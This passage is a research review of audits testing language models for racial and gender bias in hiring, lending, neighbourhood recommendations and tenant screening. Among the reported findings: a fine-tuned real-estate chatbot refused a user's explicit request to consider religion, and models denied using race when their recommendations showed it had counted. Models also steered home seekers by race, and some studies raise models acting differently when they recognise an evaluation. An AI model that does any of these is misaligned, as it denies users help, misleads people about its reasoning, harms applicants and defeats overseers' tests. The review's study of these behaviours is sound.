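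The models rated each application from 1 to 5, gave a yes or no (to an interview, a loan or urgent care), and ranked applications in groups of four. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties in the rankings, but Lukk did not. Vohra and Ravikiran compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white names, and women's names with men's. They made these four comparisons in each of three fields and three formats, for a total of 36.

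Vohra and Ravikiran ran 36 tests and used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to limit false alarms. The correction makes the threshold stricter when few of the results are strong. If only one of the 36 is strong, it counts only if chance would produce it less than once in 720 tries. None of the 36 results met the threshold.

The table compares results for Black and white names. Positive numbers favour Black names. The last column gives the smallest gap that the study had an 80% chance of detecting.

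| Test | Estimated gap | 95% interval | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, hiring (points) | +0.047 | 0.002 to 0.092 | 0.064 |
| Rating, lending (points) | +0.045 | 0.016 to 0.074 | 0.042 |
| Rating, triage (points) | +0.003 | −0.015 to 0.021 | 0.026 |
| Ranking, hiring, with extra data (places) | +0.008 | −0.044 to 0.060 | 0.074 |

Names may still have had an effect, even though none of the 36 tests passed. Chance would produce the lending result only about once in 400 tries, which is convincing for a single test but not for one of 36. The two ratings that lean towards Black applicants match the direction Lukk found, but the gaps are about half the size. Both gaps are also tiny. A gap of 0.047 points equals a model giving one Black applicant in 21 an extra point.

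In the yes-or-no hiring test, the callback gap was 0.2 percentage points, and the data make a gap much above half a point unlikely. Several models in the fourteen-model comparison had larger gaps. But Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 résumés, and a name can change a yes-or-no answer only if the application is borderline.

### What the study could have missed

A study can fail to find a bias because the bias doesn't exist or because the study is too small to detect it. To help tell these apart, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps of known size to the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. A gap of 0.50 came out as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. Gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 came out as 0.08 and 0.03, but with margins of error that included zero. The analysis can therefore find large gaps reliably, but not gaps as small as the ones in dispute. This check also can't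 show whether the models picked up the race that a name was meant to signal, and the researchers didn't measure this.

An equivalence test provides better evidence. An ordinary test checks whether a gap differs from zero, while an equivalence test checks whether it is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. Vohra and Ravikiran chose Lukk's published effects as margins: 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings. A gap passes if its whole 90% interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero. For the hiring rankings, the estimate was 0.008 with a standard error of 0.027, so the interval is

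0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027 = −0.036 to 0.052

Both ends of the interval are within 0.067 of zero, so a gap as large as Lukk's is unlikely. The hiring ratings passed more narrowly, with an upper end of 0.084, just under the margin of 0.090.

The first 150 groups of résumés were too few to settle the ranking question, since the interval reached 0.174. The researchers added 600 more groups after seeing that result. They disclose this, but the evidence is weaker than if they had fixed the sample size beforehand.

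The study leaves several possibilities open:

- In lending and triage, it could reliably detect only ranking gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 places, so it can't exclude a penalty of the size Lukk found.
- The equivalence test for hiring rankings compared Black names with white ones, but Lukk's penalty of 0.067 places was for Asian claimants. The test therefore doesn't directly rule out the penalty that Lukk reported.
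- Lukk's instructions required a strict order. The penalty may come partly from forcing models to separate claimants they would otherwise treat as equal.

Vohra and Ravikiran also gave Lukk's original appeals to their five models. Both effects had the same direction as before, but neither was distinguishable from zero. They conjecture that something about the charity appeals produces the reversal.

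Some evidence suggests a similar format effect in hiring. Bamgbelu, Teleki and colleagues report that four models gave almost equal scores to résumés that were identical except for the name (*Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias in LLM-Based Resume Evaluation*, an undated conference-style poster from Texas A&M University). When the models ranked the résumés, they put white women's names first in 40% of trials, compared with the 25% expected by chance, and Black men's names last in 34.7%. The GPT model was an exception and favoured Black men over white women.

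### Choosing between two candidates

A forced choice between two people can also reveal a preference that separate ratings barely show. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which 22 models chose between a man's and a woman's CV, both written by language models, for jobs in 70 professions. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so that neither gender had better CVs overall.

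The models chose the woman in 56.9% of about 30,700 decisions, and all 22 models significantly favoured women. Each pair of CVs appeared twice, with the names swapped, so the woman could win both times, the man could win both times, or the same CV could win under both names. The third result counts as one choice for the woman and one for the man. For women's share to reach 56.9%, the pairs in which the woman won twice must therefore outnumber those in which the man won twice by about 14% of all pairs.

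When the same models scored each CV separately from 1 to 10, women averaged less than a tenth of a standard deviation higher than men, and no individual model showed a significant difference. Rozado also replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B". When each label stood for men and women equally often, the models chose the two genders equally often, so the names had caused the preference.

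These results are compatible with Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, which showed no clear gender effect. Rozado's CVs were of similar quality and the models had to pick one, so even a slight preference could decide the outcome. Vohra and Ravikiran's applications differed in quality and could be tied. Rozado's test is closer to choosing from a shortlist of near-equal finalists, and theirs is closer to a first sift of applications of mixed quality.

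In January 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank, published a wider version of the experiment, Rozado's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*. Twenty models chose between two people in 24 scenarios. In twelve, the person chosen received a favourable outcome, such as a promotion, a tenancy or a mortgage, and in the other twelve an unfavourable one, such as redundancy, eviction or deportation.

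The models chose women 56.4% of the time when the outcome was favourable. The preference was statistically significant in every favourable scenario except the two medical ones. The share of women chosen fell to 54.1% when Rozado removed a line stating each person's gender and left only the names. When the outcome was unfavourable, the models chose men only 51.3% of the time, less often than would be expected if they simply favoured women. The experiment doesn't explain this asymmetry.

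Ethnicity had much less influence. Across all favourable decisions, the models chose white candidates slightly less often than others, and this difference disappeared when only names signalled ethnicity. As in the first experiment, language models wrote the documents, which may therefore be more uniform than real applications.

### The effect of listing order

In Rozado's hiring experiment, the order of the two CVs mattered more than gender. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 significantly favoured that position. In the later experiment, the first person received 57.2% of the favourable gender decisions, but order had little or no effect when the outcome was unfavourable.

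Vohra and Ravikiran found a smaller effect of order. Being first in a group of four improved an application's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or gender was 0.049 standard deviations. Order therefore mattered at least roughly as much as any trait they tested, but the difference is within the margin of error, so the data don't prove that it mattered more.

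Other models favour later positions. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four open-weight models on pairs of résumés in which one was deliberately stronger. All four picked the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second. Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 Pro picked it less than half the time when it came first.

The order in which candidates are presented can create a false racial gap if one group tends to appear first. Presenting every pair in both orders prevents this, because each group then gets the same benefit from position. Testing both orders doesn't help individual applicants if an employer runs the comparison only once. Rozado recommends repeating each comparison in random orders and averaging the results.

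### Why identical applications can reveal little

Many side-by-side audits show a model several copies of the same application under different names. If the model can declare a tie, a tie is the correct answer, but it doesn't show how the model would treat applications that differ.

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) found a disparity between minority and Anglo résumés that vanished when models could declare a tie. They gave nine open-weight models pairs of Australian résumés that differed only in a final section on community activities and interests. When the models had to choose, they strongly favoured whichever résumé came first, and the selection-rate ratio between minority and Anglo résumés was 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of pairs.

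Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious. It would be a poor estimate of how models judge applicants in general, but an employer with one place to fill can't record a tie either. If a company's software always has to pick one applicant, whatever breaks a tie affects real people, even if it is only position or the length of a section.

The many ties may occur because models recognise that they are being tested for racial bias and behave well. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding groups in which race didn't vary. In some, four copies of the same application differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. They then showed each model its earlier requests in a new session and asked what each request was for, first with a list of possible answers and later as an open question.

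| Applications in the group | Ties | Called a fairness test, from a list | Called a fairness or bias test, in own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, names from four racial groups | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Identical, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different, names from four racial groups | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different, names from one racial group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models recognised the obvious tests, but they also produced ties when the only difference was a hobby. The ties therefore don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference. Identical content and a recognisable test always occurred together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

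This also weakens one of Lukk's arguments. Models split money equally when only race or gender differed, but not when the causes of people's hardship differed, and Lukk took this as a sign that the behaviour was specific to protected traits. But the cause of a hardship, unlike a hobby, may be relevant to who should get help. Lukk does allow for a simpler explanation, that equal treatment is the right response to equal need. The other two explanations are that models detect the audit, or that the prompts resemble bias tests in their training data.

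The table also shows that giving models a list of answers can easily exaggerate recognition. When the list included "a test of fairness", models chose it for 74% of groups that contained no racial contrast. When they answered in their own words, they almost never described those groups that way. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in tests of whether models can recognise evaluations in general. Questions that worked well on one model could do little better than guessing on another.

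When models were given only one application, they never described the request as a fairness test. Most of the hiring audits that found racial gaps used single applications, so they are much less affected by the problem of models recognising a test.

### Whether recognising a test changes the answer

In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) studied how six open-weight models respond to prompts that resemble a test of gender bias. They described a person by a physical trait, such as long hair, and measured how likely each model was to use "he", "she" or "they". Some prompts mentioned gender or gave an explicit instruction, and others did neither.

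Gao and Kreiss measured how much a model's pronoun probabilities changed between prompts by adding up the differences and halving the total. If a model moved from 60% "he", 20% "she" and 20% "they" to 30%, 20% and 50%, the change would be (30 + 0 + 30) / 2, or 30 points out of a possible 100. The average change was around 50 points for most models. Prompts that looked more like tests generally made "he" less likely and "they" more likely. When Gao and Kreiss changed the prompts of two earlier gender-bias tests to make gender more prominent, the scores shifted and sometimes reversed.

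Recording only the pronoun a model produced also made the shifts look larger than recording the probability of each pronoun, because a small change in probability can change which pronoun the model produces.

Gao and Kreiss don't conclude that the models knew they were being tested. A model trained on text that includes many bias tests could learn that such prompts usually go with neutral answers, without inferring the purpose of the request.

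Experiments outside hiring give mixed evidence on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced bias in a donation task. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research showing that recognising a test is distinct from acting on it, and that models that mention being tested don't behave very differently. Nobody has shown that models' recognition of tests explains why the racial gaps in current hiring audits are small.

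### What a sound audit must include

An audit first has to show that the model can tell good applications from bad ones, because a model that accepts everyone will look fair. In one test, Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from an application. MiniMax-M3 lowered the applicant's average score from 72.0 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the applicant every time. A yes-or-no test that misses a change this large can easily miss the effect of a name.

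*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) included such a check for three models, then tried to provoke bias with weaker candidates, looser instructions and the kind of "culture fit" language found in real hiring. The effects of race and gender stayed very small, although the one open-weight model reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status. Finding little bias under several adverse conditions is more convincing than finding little under one. It still can't rule out bias under other conditions, since adding real company details produced large gaps in other models.

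The audit also found an apparent preference for more experienced candidates, but most of it came from the way the résumés had been built. Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake. When they reworded the hiring instructions, one version seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points. They then found that their schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications. In the original test, those applications had averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the ones paired with white names. When they compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points. Auditors need to check that every group has equally strong applications in every part of the data, including any small follow-up.

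A test should match how the employer uses the model, including the instructions, the company text, whether ties are possible and whether the model reasons before answering. When Vohra and Ravikiran let two models reason first, the advantage for Black names in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, though this test was exploratory. If an employer uses both scores and rankings, an auditor has to test both and vary the order of the applications.

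Finally, an audit should report the smallest gap it could have detected. For a test with matched pairs and yes-or-no answers, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a callback gap *g* is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × *d* / *g*²

where *d* is the share of discordant pairs. If 5% of pairs are discordant, detecting a gap of one percentage point takes about 3,900 pairs, and detecting half a point takes about 15,700. An audit of a few hundred résumés that finds no significant gap could easily have missed either.

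## Which neighbourhoods models recommend to home seekers

Home seekers can ask a chatbot where to live before they speak to an agent or landlord. If the answer depends on their race, the chatbot may be engaging in racial steering, which means directing people towards or away from neighbourhoods according to their race. Steering can keep a city segregated even if no seller or landlord turns anyone away, because Black and white home seekers look for homes in different neighbourhoods.

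The Fair Housing Act of 1968 bans the practice in the United States. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Discriminatory Conduct Under the Fair Housing Act* (1989) makes it unlawful to restrict someone's choices because of race in a way that tends to perpetuate segregated housing. Its examples include telling buyers they wouldn't be comfortable with an area's residents, exaggerating an area's drawbacks, and failing to mention its attractions. The ban also covers colour, religion, sex, disability, national origin and having children.

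A client can rarely detect steering because they don't see what the agent suggests to others. Investigators therefore use paired testers, two people of different races who tell the same agent that they have similar budgets, families and housing needs, and compare the areas the agent recommends. The Habitat Group, a trade publisher, describes a Philadelphia-area company that agreed to pay $25,000 in 2014 over allegations that its staff sent white testers to neighbourhoods they called safer and Black testers to ones they considered "rough". Federal tests from 2012 suggest that the problem was widespread. Agents were more likely to steer minority testers towards areas with less economic opportunity and more crime and pollution, even when white testers had asked about similar houses.

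Property companies are now adding chatbots to home searches. Zillow, a US listings company, offers an app inside ChatGPT and says it has fair housing safeguards, but acknowledges that no AI system is completely foolproof. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warns that such tools could steer people to only some neighbourhoods.

### GPT-4 in ten cities

In *Racial Steering by Large Language Models*, Liu, So and colleagues (2024) adapted paired testing to GPT-4. They sent it 168,000 prompts about renting and buying in the ten largest US cities where white residents are a minority. The prompts varied the home seeker's race, gender, sexuality, family status and source of income. The Star's *AI can perpetuate racist bias in real estate, study finds* (2024) describes an earlier version of the study with 1,152 prompts about New York, Chicago and San Antonio. In one prompt, a Black woman moving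 to New York with her family asked where she should buy a house.

Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 steered home seekers by race and sent minority home seekers to areas with lower scores for economic opportunity. When the prompt didn't mention race, the recommendations most resembled those for white people, a pattern they call default whiteness. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) extended this work and found that the steering of Black and white people towards areas where their own race was the majority was strongest in the more segregated cities. GPT-4 also often sent people with Section 8 vouchers, which pay part of a low-income tenant's rent, to lower-opportunity areas. Liu and colleagues list no effect of gender among their main findings, and later audits of housing advice concentrated on race, so there is little evidence on whether models steer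 women and men differently.

The opportunity score combines seven census measures: income, rent, home ownership, poverty, unemployment, public assistance and single motherhood. For each one, the researchers calculate how many standard deviations an area is above or below the city's average. They count a high income as a plus and a high poverty rate as a minus, then add up the results. For example, an area with income 1.2 standard deviations above average and poverty 0.8 below would get 2.0 points (1.2 + 0.8) from those two measures.

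High rent also raises the score, so the score is a poor guide to whether voucher holders got bad advice. A model that recommends an affordable area to a voucher holder will tend to lower the score because the area is cheap. The score is more informative when the buyers being compared have the same needs and budget.

### Seven models and three levels of detail

Samad and colleagues at the National Fair Housing Alliance (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and Grok 2 in New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston. They were still collecting answers in December 2025, although all seven models date from early that year or before. The Alliance campaigns against housing discrimination, so the researchers know the field well but have an interest in the result.

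Each prompt told the model to act as an estate agent and suggest five zip codes (US postal areas) to a buyer moving from another state. The buyer was Black, Hispanic, white or of unspecified race. There were three levels of detail:

- **Race only.** The model knew nothing else about the buyer.
- **Race and a preference.** One family wanted a house with a garage and yard for two children and a dog, and another wanted good schools, parks, safety and a sense of community. Other buyers wanted to stay within budget and have a short commute, or to live near nightlife and public transport.
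- **Race, a preference and inferred priorities.** The model also had to infer two to four things the buyer probably cared about and use them to choose the zip codes.

This makes nine prompts, one with race only and four at each of the other two levels. Each model answered every prompt 20 times for each combination of four kinds of buyer and four cities, giving 2,880 responses per model and 20,160 in total. The models had no internet access, so the results reflect what they had learned in training and don't show how a product connected to live listings would behave.

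### From lists of zip codes to a correlation

For each kind of buyer, Samad and colleagues calculated each zip code's share of all recommendations. They then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare these shares with the zip codes' racial make-up. This correlation ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 if the zip codes with the most Black residents are also the most recommended, in the same order, and −1 if the order is reversed.

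Suppose a city has six zip codes, and a model answers 20 times for a Black buyer and 20 times for a white buyer. Each buyer gets 100 recommendations.

| Zip code | Black residents | Recommendations to Black buyer | Recommendations to white buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 18 | 14 |
| B | 45% | 20 | 15 |
| C | 30% | 17 | 17 |
| D | 15% | 16 | 16 |
| E | 8% | 15 | 18 |
| F | 3% | 14 | 20 |

For the Black buyer, the two rankings differ only in the order of A and B. With *d* as the difference between a zip code's two ranks and *n* as the number of zip codes, the correlation is

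ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 2) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.94

For the white buyer, the rank correlation is −0.94. The model is therefore steering both buyers, but less than the correlations suggest. A rank correlation measures how consistent the order is, so a strong correlation doesn't necessarily mean a large difference in advice. The model still recommends every zip code to the Black buyer, the most recommended one 20 times and the least recommended one 14 times.

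The real correlations also sometimes cover very few places. The highest was 0.90, for Mistral's recommendations to Black buyers in Los Angeles. Its p-value of 0.002 implies that it covers only about eight zip codes, presumably the ones Mistral had recommended at least once. In some cities, Gemini's recommendations to white buyers varied so little that the researchers couldn't calculate a correlation. The correlations could therefore fail to show that a model gave every white buyer the same few white-majority zip codes.

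### Results by race and city

The table shows how many of the seven models had a statistically significant correlation between their recommendations and the share of a zip code's residents who were of the buyer's race. "Away" means the model tended to recommend zip codes with a smaller share of residents of that race.

| Buyer | City | Race only | With a preference | With inferred priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
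| Black | New York | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Black | Los Angeles | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Black | Chicago | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Black | Houston | 1 | 2 away | 0 |
| Hispanic | New York | 2 | 2 away | 1 away |
| Hispanic | Los Angeles | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Hispanic | Chicago | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hispanic | Houston | 1 away | 3 away | 3 away |
| White | New York | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| White | Los Angeles | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| White | Chicago | 2 | 1, and 1 away | 2 |
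| White | Houston | 1 | 4 | 3 |

These 63 significant results come from at most 252 tests, and chance alone would produce about 13. So the models as a group did respond to race. But Samad and colleagues don't mention correcting for the number of tests, and many p-values are between 0.01 and 0.05, so some individual results are probably false positives.

Some models steered Black buyers towards zip codes with more Black residents, but none did so in every city with the same type of prompt. When the prompt gave only race, Llama did so in New York, Grok in Chicago, Claude in Houston, and Mistral, GPT-4o and Claude in Los Angeles. When the prompt also included a preference, Claude was the most consistent, steering Black buyers this way in every city except Houston. DeepSeek never showed a significant correlation for Black buyers.

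Houston also differed for Hispanic buyers, whom the models steered away from Hispanic areas in every significant result. Samad and colleagues suggest that rapid gentrification may have weakened the links between race and place in the models' training text, but they didn't test this. Because results can differ this much between cities, an audit in one city is weak evidence about another.

Nearly all the results for white buyers point towards whiter zip codes, but each correlation describes only one kind of buyer. A model that recommends whiter areas to everyone would show a strong correlation for white buyers even if their race made no difference, and GPT-4's default whiteness makes this plausible. Proving that a model steers white buyers requires comparing their recommendations directly with those for other buyers.

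### What stated preferences changed

Samad and colleagues report that models usually relied more on race when told what a buyer wanted, with more models steering buyers in all three groups. Their detailed results clearly support this only for white buyers. Across the four cities, the number of significant results showing steering towards areas associated with the buyer's own group rose from 6 to 10 for white buyers, stayed at 6 for Black buyers, and fell from 5 to 1 for Hispanic buyers. The number showing steering away from Hispanic areas rose from 1 to 5.

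Some of the increase may also come from having more data. For each combination of model, city and kind of buyer, the researchers collected 80 responses to prompts that included a preference and 20 to prompts that didn't, so weaker correlations could reach significance in the larger set. Llama's correlation for white buyers in New York fell from 0.74 to 0.27 when the prompts included preferences, but both values count as steering.

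The maps of the recommendations give better evidence. In Chicago, four families all wanted a quiet area with good schools, parks, safety and community. GPT-4o and Claude directed the Black family to majority-Black zip codes on the South Side, which often had low opportunity scores. They mostly directed the white family, the Hispanic family and the family of unspecified race to the North Side, where scores were generally positive. Outside Houston, the models showed little steering of buyers focused on budget and commuting time.

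### Asking a model to infer the buyer's priorities

The third level of detail also tested whether a model would depend less on racial assumptions if it first worked out what the buyer needed, a remedy users could apply themselves. The results were mixed. For Black buyers, Claude's correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.45 in Chicago and from 0.42 to 0.36 in Los Angeles, but rose from 0.38 to 0.45 in New York. Steering of Hispanic buyers disappeared in Chicago, but in New York and Houston models still pointed them away from Hispanic areas. Results for white buyers changed little overall.

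The remedy seemed to work best for Black buyers in Houston, where no model's recommendations correlated significantly with the share of Black residents. But some models now recommended whiter zip codes to both Black and Hispanic buyers. Everyone may have received similar advice, which would be better than steering but would still leave out Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods.

The instruction's unreliability isn't surprising, because a model told to guess what a buyer wants just after being given the buyer's race may rely on a stereotype. The researchers didn't test an instruction to ignore race or to follow fair housing law, so their result doesn't show that prompts in general are useless.

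### Why the tests state race openly

A human agent can usually see or hear a tester, but a model receives only text. Stating race in the prompt avoids the ambiguity of names but is less realistic. Few people mention their race when asking about zip codes, and Samad and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot is more likely to infer it from indirect clues or from its memory of earlier conversations. An explicit label may also make a model answer more cautiously, or lead it to treat race as relevant to the request.

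In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues compared how models respond when users state their race and when they only hint at it. They asked seven models to recommend neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, sending each model 8,600 requests. Some requests included a line such as "keep in mind, I am Black". Others only mentioned things that models associate with a racial group, were written in a dialect, or gave no clue. The researchers then asked each model whether race had influenced its recommendations.

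For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the table gives the average share of residents in the recommended neighbourhoods who are of the user's own race.

| User | No clue to race | Clue given, model denied using race | Clue given, model acknowledged using race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Hispanic | 32.6% | 38.7% | 47.2% |
| Asian | 9.9% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| White | 42.6% | 42.4% | 50.0% |

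Models almost always acknowledged using race when a Black, Hispanic or Asian user stated it, but did so at most 7.7% of the time when the user only hinted at it. The middle column therefore consists mostly of cases with hints. In all seven models, the neighbourhoods recommended to Black users in that column had a share of Black residents 1.5 to 6.5 percentage points higher than those recommended to users who gave no clue about their race. So tests that state race openly probably overstate how strongly it affects recommendations in a typical conversation, but the effect doesn't depend entirely on users stating their race.

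A model answers a follow-up question by generating new text from the conversation, not by retrieving a record of how it chose the neighbourhoods. The denials are therefore not evidence of deliberate concealment, but asking the chatbot is still an unreliable way to find out how it made the choice.

### When a match could be legitimate

Some Black buyers want to live in a neighbourhood with many Black residents, and a user who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" presumably wants the model to consider their race. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that ignoring such a request would also be unfair. White users got similar neighbourhoods whether or not they mentioned race, so the default recommendations already suited them. Other users had to reveal more about themselves to get recommendations that fitted equally well.

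That argument depends on the user having asked for something to do with race. In the prompts that Samad and colleagues used, the buyer makes no such request, and the word "Black" appears only in the description given to the agent. One can still defend a model's use of race when it has no other information about the buyer, because a reader might reasonably assume that the detail was included for a purpose. This defence is much weaker for the Chicago family, who had explained what they wanted. A wish for Black neighbours might explain why the model recommended a majority-Black zip code, but there was no reason to assume that this family cared less about schools or safety than the others did.

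A guess based on someone's group can also be wrong for that person even if it is right on average. Mistakes are more likely when the model infers race from hints, since people of any race can enjoy a particular sport or cuisine. The federal rule on steering does not excuse an agent for guessing a client's tastes correctly, and Samad and colleagues point out that chatbots have no equivalent of an agent's licence or of the recourse available to clients.

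The recommendations were often poor even when judged as personalisation. When Black users stated their race, Llama 3.1 70B suggested so few different neighbourhoods that together they contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's suggestions covered more than half. A model could ask whether the user wants race to count instead of guessing, or offer a wide range of areas and let the user narrow it down. Kantharuban and colleagues recommend that a model at least disclose when it has inferred a user's identity and let the user control how it uses that information.

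### Training a model to follow fair housing rules

Developers can also train a model to decline such matching. In *A Recipe For Building a Compliant Real Estate Chatbot* (2024), Madani, Bagalkotkar and colleagues from Zillow and the University at Buffalo did this with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They used GPT-4o to write about 25,500 training examples. Around 7,200 of these taught the model to respond to requests that could lead to a breach of fair housing or lending law by explaining the problem, then giving general help that stays within the law. The model was to refuse hateful requests.

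In one example, a Christian user asked for neighbourhoods in Irvine, California, that were near beaches and fit their beliefs. GPT-4o suggested areas with well-known churches. The trained model said it couldn't recommend neighbourhoods on the basis of religion and offered beach areas instead. This is a strict interpretation of compliance, because the user had asked the model to consider religion. The answer was also less useful because two of its suggestions, Newport Beach and Laguna Niguel, are cities outside Irvine.

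GPT-4 graded the answers, partly by comparing them with reference answers that GPT-4o had written. Training raised the safety score from 67.4 to 84.6 out of 100, above the 75.0 that GPT-4o scored without the special instructions. Helpfulness on ordinary property questions rose from 83.4 to 87.7, so the model didn't become safer by refusing to help. However, the grading favours the trained model because its training examples came from the same process as the reference answers. More importantly, the scores measure whether an answer follows the intended pattern. Madani and colleagues didn't test whether the model recommends the same neighbourhoods to Black and white users who make the same request.

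### Choosing from a fixed list of homes

*Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) tested three of the newest models, GPT-5.6 luna, GPT-5.6 sol and Claude Opus 5, by giving them lists of 120 real New York rentals and asking them to pick five for an invented renter. Each of the 150 renters had a budget, a minimum number of bedrooms and a maximum commute. The same request appeared with no name, a white-sounding name, a Black-sounding name, or no name and a rent voucher.

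The names made almost no difference. With no name, GPT-5.6 luna's typical set of recommended homes was in areas where 4.2% of residents were Black, compared with 4.7% with either kind of name. Lo made 105 comparisons of the areas' income, rents and racial make-up, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. Repeating the same question changed the results more than changing the renter's identity did.

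The models also served renters about equally badly. In 39% of GPT-5.6 luna's recommendations, the list contained another suitable home that was better on rent, commute or bedrooms and no worse on the others. Neither kind of name changed this rate detectably. Only one of 48 comparisons of rent, commute and other measures of quality was significant. Claude Opus 5 recommended cheaper homes to voucher holders than to other renters, by about $28 a month when rent was measured relative to the cheapest suitable home, which may simply be helpful. Those homes were also in areas where the non-white share of residents was 2 percentage points higher, but that difference could easily be chance.

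The study could have missed modest effects. Lo estimates that it would probably have detected a $350 difference, but not a $50 one, in the monthly gap between recommended rents and the cheapest suitable ones. The homes also came from roughly the most expensive eighth of the rental market. About 38% of residents in the recommended areas were non-white, compared with 76% in the city's typical census area, so the models had less opportunity to steer anyone.

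Samad and colleagues stated race and let the models choose where to look, whereas Lo used names, fixed the list in advance and tested newer models. Any of these differences could explain why the steering didn't appear, so Lo's results don't contradict the earlier findings. If the fixed list is the reason, a property company could reduce steering by having ordinary software find every home that meets a renter's requirements before a model ranks them. Lo proposes testing this by comparing what a model recommends to the same renters when it is given a fixed list, when it searches a list itself, and when it is asked an open question about where to live, but has not yet run the experiment.

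## Rental applications and mortgage decisions

Researchers have tested language models on thousands of mortgage applications but have barely tested them on rental ones. The best-known case of alleged bias in tenant screening involved a conventional scoring product, not a language model.

### Language models as a landlord's assistant

Capistrano, Creighton and Fernández-Reino (2025) come closest to a direct test in *Ethnic and gender bias in Large Language Models across contexts*. They adapted the correspondence audit by asking models to help evaluate requests from people of different ethnic backgrounds and genders, then compared the recommendations. The models were significantly less favourable to people with names associated with ethnic minorities, particularly in housing. The size of this penalty and the differences between men and women depended on the context in the prompt. Telling a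 model to consider AI regulation or possible discrimination didn't seem to help.

Although most of the recent hiring audits found no gap or a small preference for Black applicants, that doesn't guarantee similar results in housing. But correspondence studies of landlords usually test the first contact, such as a message asking to view a flat. A name that counts against an applicant at that stage might matter less once the model also has payslips and references.

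Other studies include renting as one scenario among many. In Rozado's wider experiment, the models also favoured women when choosing a tenant, but not when choosing whom to evict. Rozado pooled the ethnicity results across all scenarios, so they don't show how ethnicity affected either decision. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) has a scenario in which a teacher with good credit and good references applies for a flat that costs more each month than the teacher earns.

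A test of tenant screening would involve giving a model complete files, with credit reports, rental histories and court records, and changing only the applicant's apparent race or gender. No such audit seems to have been published.

### How tenant-screening products work

Most landlords who screen tenants with software buy a report from a specialist company. The landlord sends the applicant's name, date of birth and often a Social Security number. The company obtains a credit report, searches court records for evictions and criminal cases, and matches what it finds to the applicant. Some products only list the records, while others turn them into a score or a recommendation to accept or decline, usually based on a cut-off the landlord has chosen.

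A rental score built from credit and court records comes from a formula or statistical model that takes a fixed set of inputs. Unlike a language model, it doesn't process an applicant's name using associations learned from text. Bias in such a score is therefore not evidence of how GPT or Claude would assess the same applicant. If a landlord pasted a screening report into a chatbot, however, the chatbot's assessment would reflect any disparity in the records and might add its own.

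### The SafeRent case

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a housing voucher that would have paid much of the rent. The management company turned her down because of a low score from SafeRent Solutions, a tenant-screening company. Louis and another Black voucher holder, Monica Douglas, brought a class action in 2022.

They alleged that the score relied heavily on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and ignored the voucher. In an invented example, a tenant owes $4,000 on credit cards and applies for a flat at $1,500 a month. If a voucher covers $1,100 of the rent, the tenant has to pay only $400, and the card debt is a much weaker reason to expect unpaid rent. A score that leaves out the voucher rates this tenant as if they had to pay the full $1,500.

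Federal law doesn't protect voucher holders as such, so the federal claim was about race. The plaintiffs argued that SafeRent's product had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic renters, who were more likely to have vouchers and tended to have lower credit scores. In 2023 the judge allowed the housing discrimination claims against SafeRent to proceed, even though the landlord made the final decision.

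SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million, and the court approved the deal in November 2024. The company also agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless independent experts had validated the score. It admitted no wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the score was discriminatory.

### How records carry disparities without naming race

A tenant's court record depends on the landlord's actions as well as the tenant's. Suppose that 12 of every 100 tenants fall behind on rent in both a mostly Black neighbourhood and a mostly white one. Landlords in the mostly Black neighbourhood file for eviction against all 12, while those in the mostly white neighbourhood file against 4 and agree payment plans with the other 8. A screening rule that rejects anyone with an eviction filing will later reject 12% of the first group and 4% of the second, although both groups fell behind equally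 often. The impact ratio is 88% / 96%, or 0.92, so the rule would still pass the four-fifths test.

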